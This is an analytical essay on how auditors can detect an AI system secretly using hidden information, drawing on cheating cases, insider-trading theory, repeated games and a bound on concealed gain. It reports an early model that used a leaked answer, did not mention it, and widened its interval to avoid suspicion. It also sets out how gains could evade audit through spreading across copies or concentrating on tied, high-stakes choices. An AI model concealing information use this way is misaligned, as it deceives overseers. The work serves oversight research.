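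### Choosing a case because it looked odd

All these calculations assume that the auditor didn't choose the case for its result. An auditor who searches 10,000 honest decisions for the strangest one has a 63% chance of finding at least one that would happen only once in 10,000 tries. To keep the false alarm rate for the whole search at 1%, the auditor should flag a decision only if an honest system would make it about once in a million tries or less.

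The jack-four call was found through a similar search, although nobody organized it. The show had streamed five days a week for almost 14 months, or about 300 episodes. At 100 hands per episode, viewers had seen about 30,000 hands, enough to expect some very odd calls. The result also affected which calls viewers remembered. If the last card had given Adelstein his straight, most people would have seen a bad call by an inexperienced player, and there would probably have been no inquiry.

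An auditor can also search through theories until one fits, and a theory with enough exceptions can fit almost any record. Miguel Angel Canela, another expert for the bridge players, called this "fishing for a hypothesis". To show the danger, he presented a different code that he said also fitted the cards. In that code, a vertical lead meant that the suit contained a king, or an ace and a four, or five cards without a jack, or that Nunes had led his only card in the suit.

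Greg Lawler, a mathematician who advised the league, corrected for such a search. He calculated a probability below 1 in 100 trillion that random placement would fit the suspected code as well as the actual placement did. He then assumed that people might have considered up to a million codes, which raised the limit to 1 in 100 million. This correction is simple, but it requires guessing how many theories people would have been willing to consider.

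Testing the theory on new data avoids that guess. Mevius had used six of Monaco's 13 matches to develop and check her theory. In the other seven, after excluding four leads, the league found that all 27 vertical cards came with an unseen high card and none of the 32 horizontal ones did. Random placement would produce that split about once in 48 quadrillion tries. The court's majority still rejected the league's new data, partly because the league had added blurred videos from another tournament to these matches and partly because it had made no allowance for diagonal cards.

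When no new data is available, the auditor can at least avoid selecting cases by their outcome. Chassang and colleagues include an auction only if the bidder could have known, before bidding, that it met the sample's criteria. They can select auctions in one city or bids above a certain level, but not auctions that a particular company won, because winners always look as if they had judged their rivals well. An auditor could apply the same rule to an AI system by examining every decision of a certain type in a certain month, including those that turned out badly.

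## How much can a system gain while hiding what it knows?

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had to estimate a number and was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted that figure without mentioning the leak. It also widened its confidence interval (its stated margin of error) to disguise its use of the answer, reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

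### What the answer alone would have shown

The true value seems to have been 0.917. Suppose honest estimates for this task scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 0.03. An honest solver's estimate would then round to 0.917 about once in 75 tries, so the submission alone would multiply the odds of hidden access by about 75. That would justify checking the log but prove little.

A narrow interval would have been a second clue, because a solver whose estimates are typically off by 0.03 has no honest basis for claiming that the value lies between 0.916 and 0.918. The wider interval removed that clue but left the exact match. In a second, slightly different account of what appears to be the same episode, Anthropic says the model tried to solve the problem independently and reasoned that its final answer shouldn't be too accurate. An answer of 0.93 with an ordinary interval would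 have given an auditor almost no evidence of hidden access.

The model's written reasoning showed that it had seen the answer and why it chose that interval. Anthropic's researchers also examined its internal activity for patterns they associate with particular concepts. They found no worrying patterns when the model wrote the search, which suggests that the leak was an accident. The model's decision could not have shown whether the search was deliberate. Once the answer appeared, patterns linked to cheating and privileged information became active, followed by patterns linked to avoiding suspicion as the model set the interval. The researchers' labels for these patterns are interpretations, but here they match what the model wrote.

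Anthropic reports this kind of concealment in less than 0.001% of interactions with early versions and did not observe it in the final version. However, the written reasoning is weaker evidence about the final version than it might seem. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that about 8% of the model's training episodes accidentally exposed its reasoning to the signal that rewards or penalizes it. Google's experimental run showed that such training can make written reasoning less revealing.

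The model gave a wider interval to look honest, although a narrow interval around the right value would have been a better answer. Economists and game theorists have studied this trade-off for decades.

### The insider who trades slowly

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models a market in which one trader, the insider, knows what a share will turn out to be worth. Other people trade at random, regardless of its value. Market makers, who set the price, see only the total of all orders, so they can't tell the insider's orders from the rest. They raise the price when the total shows net buying, because some of it may come from the insider.

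Suppose the public estimate of the share's value is $100, with a standard deviation of $10, and net random orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. In Kyle's solution for a single round of trading, the market makers raise the price by half a cent for every share of net buying. If the insider knows the share is worth $110, the average results are as follows.

| Shares the insider buys | Average price paid | Average profit |
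|---|---|---|
| 500 | $102.50 | $3,750 |
| 1,000 | $105.00 | $5,000 |
| 1,500 | $107.50 | $3,750 |
| 2,000 | $110.00 | $0 |

The insider does best by buying 1,000 shares, which moves the price only halfway to the true value of $110. With continuous trading, the insider can buy a little at a time while the price is still low, and the expected profit doubles to $10,000. The price reaches the true value only at the end. Random trading hides the insider's orders, and doubling its volume would double the insider's profit.

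Ma, Xia and Zhang (2025) point out in *Wealth or Stealth?* that Kyle's insider hides to get a better price, not to avoid punishment. They add legal penalties to the model and find that an insider among many ordinary traders will trade more than the average trader but much less than all of them combined. They also cite a study of SEC cases from the 1980s in which the insiders' trades typically made up about 11% of the day's volume in the share. The study covers only insiders who attracted the SEC's attention, so it may miss more cautious ones.

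### A secret that is best ignored

Some secrets lose their value once their owner acts on them. Aumann's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* collects work that he, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns did on this problem between 1965 and 1968, while researching arms control negotiations. In these games, one player knows a fact that stays the same throughout, and the other can learn about it only by watching the first player's actions.

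Renault (2018), a survey also called *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, includes a small game in which a thief knows which of two warehouses holds gold. The guard thinks both are equally likely to hold it and can watch only one each night. The thief gets one bar by visiting the right warehouse while the guard is at the other. Each morning the guard learns which warehouse the thief visited, but not whether any gold is missing.

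If the thief always goes to the right warehouse, he gets half a bar on average the first night. The guard then knows where the gold is and stays there, so the thief gets nothing more. A thief who ignores the secret and tosses a coin each night picks the right warehouse half the time and avoids the guard on half of those nights, for an average of a quarter of a bar a night. In the long run, no strategy does better than this, even one that uses the secret.

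In another of Renault's games, the informed player gains nothing in the long run by either using the secret fully or ignoring it, but gains one point per round by using it partially. The player randomly chooses an action at the start, with a 75% chance that it matches the secret, and repeats it in every round. The opponent becomes 75% sure of the secret after the first round and learns nothing more after that.

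A finite game leaves room for somewhat more. Neyman (2012), in *The Maximal Variation of Martingales of Probabilities and Repeated Games*, proves that over *k* rounds, a secret with *d* possible values can raise the informed player's average above its long-run level by at most

largest payoff × √(2 × ln d / k)

For the thief, the limit is about 0.012 bars a night over 10,000 nights. The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, a rate Neyman credits to Aumann and Maschler.

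A guard can respond every night, while an auditor may look at the record only once, after the last decision. But much the same mathematics gives the limit on what a system can gain from hidden information if its record has to look honest.

### A limit on concealed gain

Let each of *n* decisions have a payoff between 0 and B. The auditor compares the system's actual behaviour with the honest reference. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between the two, D, is the average logarithm of their likelihood ratio. It measures the expected evidence against the system over its whole record, in nats. For the truck agent that could see the inspection calendar, the divergence was 0.62 nats a day.

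The limit on the system's gain follows in four steps.

1. The evidence from successive decisions adds up, so D = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ, where Dᵢ is the average contribution of decision *i*.
2. Let Tᵢ be the amount of probability that the system moves from some options to others at decision *i*, compared with the honest reference. Moving probability from the worst option to the best gains at most B, so the gain from that decision is at most B × Tᵢ.
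3. *Pinsker's inequality* states that Tᵢ is at most √(Dᵢ/2).
4. By the *Cauchy-Schwarz inequality*, the sum of these square roots is largest when the evidence is spread evenly over the decisions. Their sum is therefore at most √(nD/2).

Together, these steps give

total expected gain ≤ B × √(nD/2)

With B = 1, n = 10,000 and D = 0.02, the system can gain at most √(10,000 × 0.02 / 2) = 10 units in total, or a thousandth of the maximum payoff per decision. Its record differs so little from honest play that a test with a 1% false alarm rate can flag it at most about 3.6% of the time.

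This limit can't be much tighter. If every decision is an even choice between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0, a system that picks the better one 50.1% of the time gains 0.001 per decision, and its total divergence is almost exactly 0.02.

If D stays at 0.02, a longer record allows a larger total gain but a smaller gain per decision.

| Decisions | Largest total gain | Largest gain per decision |
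|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.0001 |

An auditor can't determine D from a record, and a system that passes a particular test may still have a large D if the test measured the wrong thing. But the auditor can test for gain directly by subtracting the average payoff an honest system would get in each case from the actual payoff. Over 10,000 decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1, luck gives an honest system's total a standard deviation of at most 50. An auditor who flags totals more than 116 above the honest average has a false alarm rate of about 1% or less. A system that gains 200 units on average would exceed that threshold about 95% of the time, however it used the hidden information. A system that gains 50, or 0.005 per decision, would usually pass.

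### What the auditor has to know

The limit is useful only to an auditor who knows the honest reference, later learns the hidden facts, and sees every decision, and each of these conditions is hard to meet.

A small error in the honest reference can hide the gain the auditor is looking for. If the auditor overestimates an honest system's average payoff by 0.001 per decision, a system could gain 10 units over 10,000 decisions and still look ordinary. The payoff of a single run can have a standard deviation of 0.5, so estimating the average to within 0.001 by rerunning the system could take 250,000 runs.

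Whether the auditor learns the hidden facts matters even more. Suppose the truck agent takes the detour on 40% of inspection days and never on other days. Inspections happen on half of all days, so it takes the detour on 20% of days overall, the same rate as an honest agent. An auditor who never learns which days had inspections would calculate a divergence of zero. But the agent makes the right choice on 70% of days, compared with 50% for an honest agent, which adds up to 2,000 extra correct choices over 10,000 days. An auditor who knew which days had inspections would see the difference within a few weeks.

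Decisions missing from the record cause a similar problem. A company may run a hundred copies of one AI system, each of which makes 10,000 decisions and has a divergence of 0.02. Each copy can gain up to 10 units, so together they can gain up to 1,000. An auditor who checks each copy separately will probably clear nearly all of them. The combined record has a divergence of 2, which gives a well-chosen test a reasonable chance of detecting the access. The poker cheats at UltimateBet benefited from the same weakness when they spread their play over many usernames.

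The derivation also assumes that each payoff depends only on its own decision. If one early choice determines what the system can earn for the rest of the year, the auditor should treat the year's earnings as the payoff of that choice, which makes B much larger. The limit covers only recorded decisions. A system that passes the secret to someone else may gain nothing from its own decisions while the other party profits.

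### One choice can be enough

*System and Method for Detecting Collusion in Online Gaming via Conditional Behavior* (2006), an Information Extraction & Transport patent covering online poker, argues that colluding players gain nothing, and so pose no problem, if they don't act on what they have learned or if they act consistently with fair play.

The first part is true of the game, because a player can't profit from knowing the hidden cards if its decisions are independent of them. The second part depends on what "consistent with fair play" means. The limit on concealed gain supports the argument if the phrase means that a long series of decisions has the same statistical relation to the hidden facts as honest play. The argument fails if the phrase means only that an honest player might have made each decision.

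Suppose an AI agent advises an investment fund on which of two companies to buy. The companies look equally good on the visible information, and isolated copies of the agent choose each one half the time. A leaked email reveals that one company is about to lose a lawsuit, which makes the other worth $100 million more to the fund. An agent that has read the email always picks the better company, while one that hasn't does so half the time, so the leak is worth $50 million on average.

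The agent's choice only doubles the odds of hidden access, so any test of that choice with a 1% false alarm rate will detect hidden access at most 2% of the time when it exists. Yan's two-set rule would give the verdict "nothing either way". A long run of correct choices would be revealing, but a fund may make only one purchase of this size in several years.

Chess gives some evidence of how much a single piece of help can be worth. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had two equally weak versions of a chess program play each other while a much stronger version sometimes suggested a move to one side. A win counted as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

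| Help per game | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.51 |
| One suggestion at a random moment | 0.51 |
| One well-timed suggestion | 0.71 |
| Two well-timed suggestions | 0.82 |

Chance can't explain the differences, because each average comes from a million games. The random suggestion did no measurable good, so nearly all the benefit came from getting help at the right moment. Both players were programs, and Keren has not yet tested the effect on people. The stronger version supplied better analysis rather than a secret fact, but an auditor faces the same difficulty when one decision among dozens accounts for the gain.

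So little help is difficult to detect from the moves. *Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) presents a test for accuracy that rises just after a position becomes difficult. In simulated matches of 40 games, the test caught every player who had help with half of their moves, but almost none who had help with only a few moves per game. Turk and Polson regard this as a limit of any method that relies on the quality of moves alone. The simulated players came from a simple statistical model designed to contain the pattern the test looks for, so detection could be even harder in real games.

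Fear of detection may also lead people to save hidden information for the cases where it matters most. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, in *Legal risk and insider trading*, studied 530 SEC investigations and found that when insiders faced higher expected penalties, they traded less on each tip and concentrated on more valuable tips. Whether AI systems would respond to monitoring in the same way is unknown.

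An auditor can include unequal stakes in the limit. If Bᵢ is the largest possible payoff of decision *i*, the same steps give

total expected gain ≤ √(D/2) × √(B₁² + B₂² + … + Bₙ²)

With D = 0.02, a system can gain at most $10 from ten thousand decisions worth up to $1 each. If one of those decisions is instead worth up to $10,000, the limit rises to about $1,000, nearly all of it from that decision. The limit depends on the squares of the stakes, so a few large decisions can raise it more than thousands of small ones. An auditor can identify these large decisions before the system makes them.

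The greatest danger is a large decision on which the visible information is evenly balanced. If honest copies would choose the better option only 1% of the time, choosing it would draw attention, because it would multiply the odds of hidden access by up to 100. A choice between tied options gives no such warning. As a precaution, the fund could have isolated copies of the agent assess the two companies. If the copies split evenly, the fund could decide by tossing a coin that the agent can't see or influence. The visible information gives no reason to expect a worse result from the coin toss, and a leaked email couldn't affect the choice.
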